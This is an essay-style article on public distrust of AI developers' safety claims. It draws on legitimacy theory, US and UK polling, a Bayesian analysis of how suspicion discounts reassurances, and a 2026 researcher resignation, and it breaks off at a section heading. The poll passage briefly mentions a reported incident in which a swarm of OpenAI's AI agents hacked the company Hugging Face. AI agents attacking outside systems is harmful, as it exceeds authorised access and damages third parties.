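# Conspiratorial Distrust of AI Developers and the Legitimacy of Safety Claims

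## Safety claims, legitimacy and conspiratorial distrust

Conspiratorial distrust of AI developers is the belief that the companies building advanced AI, or the officials who oversee them, secretly work together to deceive the public about how dangerous the technology is. Some people think a company's warnings about its own product are covert advertising for the product's power. Others think that AI companies ask for regulation to shut out smaller rivals, or that the outside experts who inspect AI systems take part in the deception.

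Conspiratorial distrust matters because hardly anyone can check an AI system's dangers themselves. A citizen who wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon has to rely on reports from the developer or a government tester, and is unlikely to believe even an honest report from a source they suspect of lying. Such suspicions can also be correct, as in 2006, when US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the big American tobacco companies had conspired for decades to mislead the public about smoking. "Conspiratorial" here therefore describes the content of a belief and leaves open whether it is true.

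### Safety claims and ways of doubting them

A safety claim is a statement by a developer or regulator about how safe an AI system is. It may be a reassurance that the risks are acceptable or under control, or a warning that a system, or AI in general, is dangerous. Either kind can serve the interests of whoever makes it, so a warning from an interested party is as open to suspicion as a reassurance. A car mechanic who says "your brakes are fine" may be covering up a botched repair, and one who says "your brakes will fail within a month" may be trying to sell a new set.

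AI developers put most of their formal safety claims into a few types of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the company's tests and conclusions. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their first frameworks in 2023 and 2024. In a risk report, a developer argues for an overall judgement about how much danger its models pose. Governments make safety claims too. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models from the leading companies, and in late 2024 they published joint results on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Few members of the public read any of these documents. They are more likely to encounter safety claims in news stories about what a chief executive said in an interview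 or a post.

A listener's doubt about a safety claim can be ordinary or conspiratorial. Ordinary distrust is the expectation that someone may be incompetent, careless or self-interested, as when a customer suspects a mechanic of padding the bill. Conspiratorial distrust adds secrecy and partners, as when the customer believes that all the garages in town have secretly agreed to condemn sound brakes and share the profits. A customer with ordinary distrust can get a second opinion from another garage and trust it, but one who suspects a conspiracy will assume that the other garage is part of it. That customer may also suspect an inspector who clears the garages.

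Conspiracy mentality is a trait of the person doing the doubting: a general readiness to explain events by secret plots. A customer high in this trait suspects the garages, and also the water company and the referee at Saturday's match. Psychologists measure it by questionnaire. In one widely used version, which Martin Bruder and colleagues published in 2013, people rate how likely they think it is that five general statements are true, for instance that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions. None of the five concerns a particular plot, and a high score is no evidence about whether the local garages really are colluding. (The causes of such beliefs are a separate subject, with a research literature of its own.)

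Calibrated trust rises and falls with how trustworthy the other party is. A customer with calibrated trust relies on a mechanic whose repairs have held up and goes elsewhere once they stop holding up. The same customer has almost no trust in a crook.

Unverifiable authority means asking to be believed because of one's position or expertise when outsiders have no way to check the claim. This makes it hard for them to calibrate their trust. For example, a mechanic who cites thirty years in the trade but won't let customers see the car may be right about the brakes, but the customers can't check. Safety claims about AI often have this form because the developer ran the tests itself, on its own computers, sometimes with questions it keeps secret. There can be good reasons for the secrecy, since publishing test questions about making biological weapons would help people learn to make them. But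 outsiders still have only the developer's standing by which to judge the conclusion.

### Legitimacy and trustworthiness

A claim or rule is legitimate when people accept it, or have reason to accept it, even if they dislike it. For example, a driver may think a speed limit is too low but keep to it because the council had the right to set it. Perceived legitimacy depends on whether people accept the claim or rule, and normative legitimacy on whether they have good reason to, which an opinion poll cannot establish. The public could therefore accept a worthless reassurance from a developer that is good at public relations, and reject a careful and correct one.

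The standard account of perceived legitimacy comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman, who defined it in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) as a generalised perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of the society around it. Because the perception is generalised, Suchman argues, it rests on the organisation's history as a whole and can survive a single scandal. He adds that an organisation can break its society's norms and stay legitimate as long as nobody notices.

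Suchman also distinguished three sources of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, when people support an organisation because it does something for them. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing, or doing it in the right way. Cognitive legitimacy is deeper, because it belongs to arrangements that people take for granted and hardly think to question. For example, most airline passengers have never wondered who certified the aircraft. AI developers have plenty of pragmatic legitimacy with customers who find their products useful, but it transfers poorly to safety claims, since a person may find a chatbot handy for drafting letters and have no view on whether its maker tests it honestly. The industry is also too young for anyone to take its safety testing for granted. Its safety claims therefore depend on moral legitimacy, which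 a company has to earn from people who are paying attention to what it does.

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied how authorities earn legitimacy. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) draws on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents about the police, the courts and their own behaviour, and on second interviews with about half of them a year later. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more, and this mattered more than their fear of punishment. Their sense of legitimacy depended less on whether they had won or lost than on whether they thought the procedure was fair, with a chance to put their side and an official who seemed neutral and treated them with respect. Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their compliance, and many of them had dealt with a police officer or judge in person. Almost nobody has dealt in person with a company's safety team, so it is unclear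 how far the finding applies to AI developers. It bears more directly on public rules for AI than on a company's own statements.

Suchman and Tyler explain how organisations come to be believed, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill asked whether being believed is the right goal. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, she argued that we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, rather than more trust in general, because trusting a swindler is harmful. By trustworthiness she means competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand, so a person can be trustworthy about brakes but not about tax. It follows that organisations should first be trustworthy, then give people usable evidence of it and let them decide whether to trust.

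By O'Neill's argument, a poll finding that 74% of people distrust AI executives is bad news if the executives are trustworthy and good news if they are not, and the poll alone cannot establish whether they are.

### How much distrust there is

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Asked how much they trusted these leaders, 45% said none at all, 29% said not so much, 21% said some and 3% said a lot. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults nationwide and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). It ran from 24 to 27 September, after a run of security breaches that included a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Just after the poll,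 President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, so the answers cannot reflect that promise.

Many people who distrust AI executives also worry about AI. In the same poll, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a fear some AI executives have voiced. Since 74% had little or no trust in AI executives, at least 47% (73 + 74 − 100) hold both views, though they may have picked up the fear elsewhere. The poll also found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% were opposed. At least 60% therefore both distrust the executives and want the standards.

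Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has a larger sample, 5,119 adults, and a more specific question. In February 2026, Pew asked how much confidence people had "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Thirty-eight percent answered "not too much" and 21% "none", a total of 59%. Distrust was considerably stronger in Quinnipiac's poll, especially at the bottom of the scale, where 45% had no trust at all. Some of the gap may be a real change between February and September, and some is probably due to wording. Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac about the people who lead them, and Pew's respondents could choose from five levels of confidence or say they were not sure.

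Pew had asked the same question in August 2024, when the share with little or no confidence in the companies was also 59%. Over the next eighteen months, the share with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. At the start of 2026, somewhat more Americans therefore doubted the government as a regulator than doubted the companies.

Trust in how businesses in general use AI has not steadily collapsed either. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, so it is only a rough guide to feelings about AI developers. Trust fell more sharply among 18- to 29-year-olds. Between 2025 and 2026, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and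 the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

A survey of young Americans by CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab found similar distrust. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, from August 2026, reports that the survey asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology figures to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each one, ranging from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has called for stricter safeguards and promised to slow the development of the most advanced models, was distrusted by 75%. The figure for Sam Altman of OpenAI was 69%, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*. Amodei's warnings have not made this age group trust him more than Altman, his main competitor.

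Wilkins also reports that 35% of respondents trusted Nadella. Added to the 65% who distrusted him, that leaves no room for people who had never heard of him or had no opinion. If respondents had to pick a side, some of the measured distrust is just unfamiliarity, which would affect the scores of less famous people most. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the general problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust", with roots in decades of scepticism toward large institutions.

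O'Neill was wary of applying that phrase to British public life in 2002. She pointed out that people who tell pollsters they trust nobody still rely on the institutions they complain about. Something similar is true of AI. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, ranks AI tenth for distrust among 198 categories of business, yet reports that people's use of it kept rising after trust in the industry peaked in October 2025. However, use is weak evidence of trust in safety claims, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is relying only on the recipe.

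Reputation does not track distrust of executives very closely either. Anthropic came fifteenth in the May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible brands (Axios, 2026). Three months later, three quarters of young adults in another poll said they did not trust its chief executive. The two polls covered different populations and asked different questions. Party also matters more than it used to. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was twelve points.

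British attitudes are similar when AI firms are compared with other industries. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms and that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five are not fans of the AI giants. Dislike is different from disbelief, because a person can dislike a company for using too much electricity and still believe its safety reports. YouGov asked 5,697 British adults only about favourability in January 2025 for *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025). British support for regulation is close to American support. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 66%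 want close regulation of AI firms even if it slows development and innovation.

The best comparison across countries measures trust in governments, not companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the share of people in each country who trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last, at 31%, against an average of 54%. Singapore had 81% and Indonesia 76%, and North Americans and Europeans were generally more sceptical than Southeast Asians. Distrust is not simply a pattern of rich, English-speaking countries, since Singapore is very rich, has English as an official language and ranked at the top. Many people abroad share Americans' doubts about the US government. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European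 Union and 27% for China.

None of these polls shows how much of the distrust it measures is conspiratorial. Respondents who have no trust at all in AI executives may think they are reckless, greedy or not up to the job, or may think they are working with regulators to fake an emergency, but they all give the same answer. Quinnipiac's figures provide at most a loose upper limit. People who believe in a plot by AI leaders presumably don't report "some" trust in them, so believers should be mostly within the 74%, but they could be nearly all of that group or a small fraction of it. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people whether they believe specific claims, such as that AI companies secretly agree to exaggerate the dangers of their products.

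## How suspicion of the speaker weakens a safety claim

A reassurance is informative only if the speaker might have said something else, so a listener who suspects that a developer would call its system safe whatever the tests showed learns little when it does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how little the listener learns and what changes when an outside evaluator agrees with the developer.

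The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a speaker is to make a statement if it is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the listener's belief in the statement unchanged.

### A worked example

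Suppose a listener thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 1. The developer then announces that the system is safe. A candid developer reports what its tests found, but the tests are imperfect, so it says "safe" with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.2 if it is not. A deceptive developer always says "safe", whatever its tests found.

Suppose a listener starts with even odds that a system is safe, and an honest developer would say "safe" with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe. For a listener with no suspicion, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so the announcement raises the probability that the system is safe from 0.5 to 0.82. Now suppose the listener thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer is a deceiver, who would say "safe" either way. The chance of hearing "safe" is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.97 if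 the system is safe and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76 if it is unsafe. Because these chances are so close, the announcement hardly distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one.

| Suspicion that the developer is a deceiver | Chance of hearing "safe" if it is safe | Chance of hearing "safe" if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
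| 70% | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.995 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.51 |

The table's figures don't depend on whether the developer is actually deceptive, so this listener's belief in safety is 0.56 even when the company is honest. Better testing would barely raise it. Even if the listener believed that a candid developer's tests were never wrong, 70% suspicion would keep belief in safety at 0.59.

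The reassurance also makes the listener more suspicious. A deceiver always says "safe", while a candid developer says it 55% of the time (the average of 0.9 and 0.2, since the listener thinks safe and unsafe systems are equally likely). Hearing it is therefore mild evidence of deceit, and suspicion rises from 70% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.55), or about 81%. If the developer releases four more systems and calls each of them safe, and the listener never finds out whether any of them was, suspicion reaches 98%, even if all five claims were true.

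Developers often point to an outside evaluator, such as METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models and whose independence some people dispute. Suppose an evaluator is as accurate as a candid developer and also says "safe". If the listener trusts the evaluator completely, the two likelihood ratios multiply (1.28 × 4.5 = 5.74) and belief in safety reaches 0.85. If the listener suspects the evaluator as much as the developer, but independently, the combined ratio is 1.28 × 1.28 = 1.63 and belief reaches 0.62. If the listener thinks that either both are candid or both are lying, belief reaches only 0.57, about one percentage point higher than with the developer's claim alone.

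Adding more evaluators makes this listener less confident that the system is safe. If nine evaluators agreed with the developer, and the listener thought all of them would take part in any deception, belief in safety would fall to 53% and suspicion would rise to 93%. Ten honest testers who sometimes make mistakes would all call a safe system safe only about a third of the time, so unanimous agreement makes collusion seem more likely to the listener.

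Ordinary distrust can weaken a developer's own assurance as much as conspiratorial distrust does. A listener who thinks the developer is careless, with a 60% chance of calling an unsafe system safe, puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.60 after hearing the developer's assurance. An outside evaluator whom this listener trusts would raise that probability to 0.87, compared with 0.57 for the listener who thinks the evaluator is part of any deceit.

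### Statements against interest

A warning, by contrast, is equally persuasive in this example however suspicious the listener is, because the deceiver never says "unsafe". A listener who hears that word therefore knows that the developer is candid. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so belief that the system is dangerous rises from 0.50 to 0.89, whether the listener began with no suspicion or with 95%. Most people would believe a mechanic who admits that his own garage botched the brakes, because a liar would not make such a statement against his own interest.

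People do seem to reason roughly this way in simple settings. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment that Gershman ran with three colleagues, in which participants played prospectors choosing between two mines. Some were told that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold. Since the tycoon never planted rocks, finding rocks was reliable evidence about the mine. Others were told that a bandit would sometimes replace the contents with rocks, which made gold the more reliable evidence. Participants learned more from rocks in the tycoon's version than in the bandit's, as Bayes' rule predicts, although they leaned towards good news overall. However, the experimenters told participants whether gold or rocks might be planted, while people listening to AI companies have to guess in which direction the companies might mislead them.

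The force of a warning depends on the listener's guess about what a deceiver would say. Suppose the listener comes to think that warnings help sell a product by making it sound powerful, and that a deceiver is therefore as likely to warn as to reassure, whatever the truth. At 70% suspicion, a warning then raises belief in danger only to 0.61, instead of 0.89. A reassurance raises belief in safety to 0.60, well short of the 0.82 that a trusted developer would get. This is slightly higher than the earlier 0.56 because the listener now expects some deceivers to warn instead of reassure. Neither statement now changes this listener's belief very much.

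Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described AI companies in much this position in September 2026, when it observed that almost every version of their pitch "sounds suspicious". If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing. (Whether fear really does sell AI is a question about the companies' incentives, and the arithmetic cannot answer it.)

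A speaker whose words no longer count can still show sincerity by giving up something valuable. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is evidence of sincerity to the extent that a deceiver would be less willing to make the same sacrifice. If a sincere person is five times as likely as a deceiver to give up a large sum to make a statement, seeing someone do so lowers a listener's suspicion of deceit from 70% to about 32%. Suspicion falls by much less if the listener thinks somebody is secretly refunding the money.

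Even a convincing sacrifice doesn't show that the speaker is right. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, a study of political persuasion, divides a source's credibility into trustworthiness (the intention to give accurate information) and expertise (the ability to do so). Giving up money is evidence only of trustworthiness, and a sincere person can still be badly mistaken about what a future AI system will do.

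### How a suspicion survives contrary evidence

Evidence usually tests a belief together with side assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses, so a person who meets contrary evidence can give up one of those assumptions and keep the belief. Gershman's opening example is the planet Uranus, which strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that they knew of all the planets. In 1845 they calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier used the same method to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and he died convinced that a planet called Vulcan existed. It did not, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the oddity.

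Gershman borrows a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for how much of the blow the main belief should take. Suppose a listener is 70% sure that a company is hiding a danger, and an outside evaluator then finds nothing wrong. The report rules out the combination of a company hiding a danger and an evaluator honest and able enough to find it. Write *s* for the listener's suspicion beforehand and *e* for the probability that the evaluator would be honest and able even if the company were hiding something. Then:

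suspicion afterwards = *s* × (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *e*)

If *e* is 0.9, the clean report cuts suspicion from 70% to 19%. If *e* is 0.1, suspicion only falls to 68%, because the listener mostly concludes that the evaluator is dishonest or incompetent. Strong suspicion is hard to shift even when the listener is open-minded about the evaluator. Someone who starts at 99% and gives the evaluator a fifty-fifty chance of being honest and able ends at 98%. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* offers a similar explanation of why many Americans kept believing that the 2020 presidential election was rigged while courts dismissed lawsuit after lawsuit.

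The formula favors the suspicious listener by assuming that the evidence was certain to appear in every case it does not rule out. That is fairly reasonable for a clean report, since an evaluator who was in on the deceit would be sure to write one. It is much less reasonable for an odd event that the suspicion gave no reason to expect, and such an event should weaken the suspicion more than the formula implies.

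Gershman points out that people exploit this structure when they attack a whole source of evidence. The tobacco industry did not have to refute each study of smoking if it could persuade people that research on smoking was unreliable in general, because new studies would then have little effect on what they believed.

The same evidence can also push two reasonable people in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when this can happen. If two people agree on how the evidence depends on the truth of a claim, and nothing else affects the evidence, it must move them the same way. They can move in opposite directions only if another factor, such as the speaker's honesty, also affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor. Suppose the listener with 70% suspicion thinks that deceivers issue reassurances mainly when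 they have something to hide, so they always do it if the system is unsafe and do it half the time if it is safe. The announcement then lowers this listener's belief in safety from 0.50 to 0.45, while raising a trusting listener's to 0.82.

In an experiment that Scott Plous published in 1991, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown in nuclear technology that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more confident that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more confident that it is not. Jern and colleagues, who reinterpret the experiment, suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged safety by whether they were contained, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant would not break down at all. Both groups could have reasoned soundly from their different assumptions. An AI company's account of an incident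 that it caught in time could easily divide readers in the same way.

### When resistance becomes untestable

It is reasonable to keep a suspicion despite contrary evidence when the extra assumption needed to keep it was already plausible and has consequences that can be checked. Astronomers who assumed that Neptune existed could work out where to point their telescopes. If American tobacco companies were colluding, their files would contain evidence of it, and lawyers who obtained the files found plenty.

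Bayes' rule also gives a test for when a belief has stopped responding to evidence. In the worked example, the listener with 70% suspicion expects the developer to say "safe" with probability 0.865, which would raise suspicion to 81%, and "unsafe" with probability 0.135, which would lower it to zero. Weighted by probability, the two results average 70%, the listener's starting suspicion. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and it always holds for a consistent reasoner, so if one answer would increase a suspicion, the opposite answer must reduce it. The essay *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* points out that real people's beliefs often violate this property by drifting in predictable directions.

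A person who becomes more suspicious whether a company reassures, warns or stays silent breaks the rule that an observation can support a belief only if a different observation would have counted against it. Since every outcome would raise their suspicion, they could raise it now without waiting for the evidence. One can check whether a suspicion is testable by asking the person, before the next piece of evidence arrives, what result would make them less suspicious. A trusting person can fail the same test, for example by taking every clean report as proof that a company is careful and every reported incident as proof that it is honest.

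Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply this standard. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts that standard Bayesian assumptions make all predictable polarization irrational, however much people's background beliefs or trust in sources differ. He argues that these assumptions are too strict and that some predictable polarization is rational. Even if he is right, asking what would lower a suspicion is a good way to find out whether further evidence is worth offering.

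### How far people reason this way

Real listeners do not hold exact probabilities, and AI systems are not simply safe or unsafe. There is also much evidence that people depart from Bayes' rule in ways that matter here.

Jern and colleagues tested their account on 417 people recruited online, who judged which class of disease a patient had after seeing two conflicting test results. The researchers varied the test results so that a consistent reasoner would become more certain, less certain or neither. People shifted in the predicted directions. In one version of the task, 43% became more certain where they should have, compared with 22% in the control group. But more than half of those who should have become more certain did not, and the researchers claim only "qualified support" for their account.

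People may also be slower to doubt a source than the calculation implies. In *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024), 119 people read short reports from sources of uncertain validity and then learned facts that clashed with the reports. One report described a student, Tom, as a cold and orderly science-fiction type, but he turned out to be training to teach disabled children. Asked to explain the clash, most people invented a story, for instance that Tom had had a hard time growing up. Only 8% suggested that the report might be wrong. Across all three scenarios the figure was 37%, with a high of 60% for one about physical evidence. These participants had no stake in Tom and no reason to suspect a plot, so the result is little evidence about people who already distrust a company. It does suggest that almost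 everyone makes side assumptions easily, and that these assumptions can protect a source as well as discredit one.

Committed conspiracy believers fit the rational model worst. Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, reanalysed eight studies in which 8,590 participants had rated pairs of incompatible explanations, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her own death. They converted the ratings into probabilities and counted a person as incoherent if the two probabilities added up to more than 1. The strongest believers had a 91% probability of being incoherent. It is fairly easy to be incoherent in this sense, since giving one theory 60% and the other 50% is enough, and in earlier work under 3% of people outright endorsed both theories in such a pair. Still, someone whose probabilities add up to more than 1 is not following Bayes' rule.

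Gershman claims only that a perfectly rational person could resist contrary evidence in this way, and leaves open whether people do. Motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them, could produce much of the same behaviour. The philosopher Mandelbaum goes further and argues that belief change works more like an immune system protecting the self than like Bayesian updating. The worked example is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of how much suspicion weakens a safety claim. Even a listener with no emotional stake would be barely reassured by a developer they strongly suspect, and a listener who enjoys being suspicious may be reassured even less.

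### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He did not call the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

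Coxon anticipated the suspicion that the warning used fear to sell AI. He wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. His denial is almost no evidence, because someone taking part in a stunt would say the same. Better evidence is that, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (become his to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, although he feared that it would, which is a surprisingly mild charge for someone trying to cause a sensation.

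Colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

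The thread's reported view count rose from over 115 million on 9 September (Mills) to 142 million on 10 September (Axios) and 169 million on 13 September (paddo). Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. He warns against taking reach as a sign of credibility, because repetition can make a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true.

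Many critics did not see the resignation as a sacrifice. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, discussed it alongside a push for new regulation and said Coxon had worked at Anthropic for six weeks rather than four months. The Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, made the fullest case that the affair was a campaign. It conceded that a company about to sell shares to the public would seem to be sabotaging itself by announcing that its product might wipe out humanity, but concluded that the whole affair was "an op". It argued that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted to frighten the public into regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is meant to restrain. On this account, the warning was an advertisement rather than a statement against interest.

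The Daily Wire supported this by noting that Coxon was new to the company and that nothing suggested he had given up his OpenAI equity. It added that officers of three advocacy groups had shared his thread within fifteen minutes, and that the groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor.

Some of these doubts are fair. Coxon told Mills that he still holds OpenAI equity, so he could gain if his warning made AI companies look more powerful. But he also suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, which would be unlikely to raise the value of OpenAI's shares. He lost his Anthropic equity because his stay there was short. How strongly that loss suggests he is sincere depends on how much the equity was worth, and Mills gives no figure.

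The quick support from advocacy groups is weak evidence of a plot, because groups that campaign on AI risk would probably have shared such a thread within minutes anyway. Coxon had planned the announcement to some extent, since The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive on it shortly before he posted, but honest whistleblowers also talk to journalists in advance. When a Fox News presenter asked whether he had coordinated the resignation with anyone else, he said no. The shared funder is a better reason to look further, because records of payments or messages could confirm or refute a connection.

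The Daily Wire treated the support from Coxon's colleagues much as the suspicious listener treats an evaluator who would be part of any deceit. It acknowledged that media reports took their agreement as corroboration, but argued that the agreement could instead make the regulatory capture theory more plausible. This argument has some force, because an accusation looks less damaging to a company when its own chief executive mostly agrees with it. But if agreement from Hubinger and Amodei makes a plot more likely, then a public quarrel between them and Coxon would have had to make it less likely, and The Daily Wire named no event that would have counted against its theory. It did, however, separate the claim from the speaker, arguing that people should take the dangers of AI seriously even if those raising them have bad motives.

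## Are AI safety warnings a corporate strategy?

People who believe that AI companies' warnings are strategic disagree about what the strategy is. Some think the warnings advertise a product's power. Others think they draw attention away from harm the companies are already doing, or help the companies win rules that shut out competitors. These accusations need separate tests because they predict different behaviour. A company using warnings as advertising wants customers to hear them, for instance, while a company seeking favourable rules mainly needs legislators to act on them.

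### Warnings as advertising

In a Los Angeles Times column in March 2023, the technology journalist Brian Merchant accused AI startups of profiting from public fear of their products. He argued that a company that seems to have built something terrifyingly powerful can sell it to businesses afraid of being left behind.

Critics who see safety warnings as a corporate strategy often point to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the warning had made headlines around the world for a little-known research group. Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 is open to the same suspicion.

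The accusation fits warnings about what a particular product can do, since a model that is good at breaking into computers is probably also good at writing software. It fits the warnings of September 2026 less well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, and RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that growing alarm drove stocks down. Sam Altman had just postponed OpenAI's first public sale of shares, calling it "an ill-advised moment" because of safety concerns. Frightening announcements may still bring in customers, but only the companies have the sales figures that would show whether they do.

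### Warnings as a distraction

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have argued for years that talk of extinction hides what AI companies are doing now. The newsletter of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticises a proposal for tighter controls on AI chips and more federal money for alignment research. The proposal places the danger in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the newsletter objects that this leaves out "the large-scale theft of creative work", the exploitation of workers who clean up the systems' output and the pollution of the information people rely on. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a May episode to a panel on existential threats hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, which they described as part of his "descent into doomerism". Sanders has long criticised large corporations, so in their view the distraction works even on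 people who don't want to help AI companies.

This accusation can hold even if nobody planned the distraction. A legislature has limited time, and the hours it spends on superintelligence can't go to copyright or wages. A company also looks better when the topic is future catastrophes, where it is the expert whose help everyone needs, than when the topic is present harms, where it is the defendant. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) makes a related complaint that the extinction scenarios in newspapers are "primarily a vessel for fear" and don't lead to realistic changes in policy. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright suits over AI, so he has an interest in which harms get attention.

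The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this accusation in experiments published in 2025, by showing news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the bigger concern. So fear of extinction doesn't seem to reduce individual readers' other worries. It could still take attention from other issues in newsrooms or parliaments, but the experiments didn't measure that.

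Experts don't seem to treat it as a choice either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five risks they expected to do the most severe harm within five years included dangerous capabilities and weapons, as well as false information and the concentration of power. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. However, catastrophic outcomes included a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single very destructive hurricane can cause.

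Some critics of the industry have come to see the fear as useful to their own side. Merchant still rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but suggests in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that the idea may help fuel the movement against big technology companies. If he is right, the warnings do not work well as a distraction.

### Warnings as a route to regulatory capture

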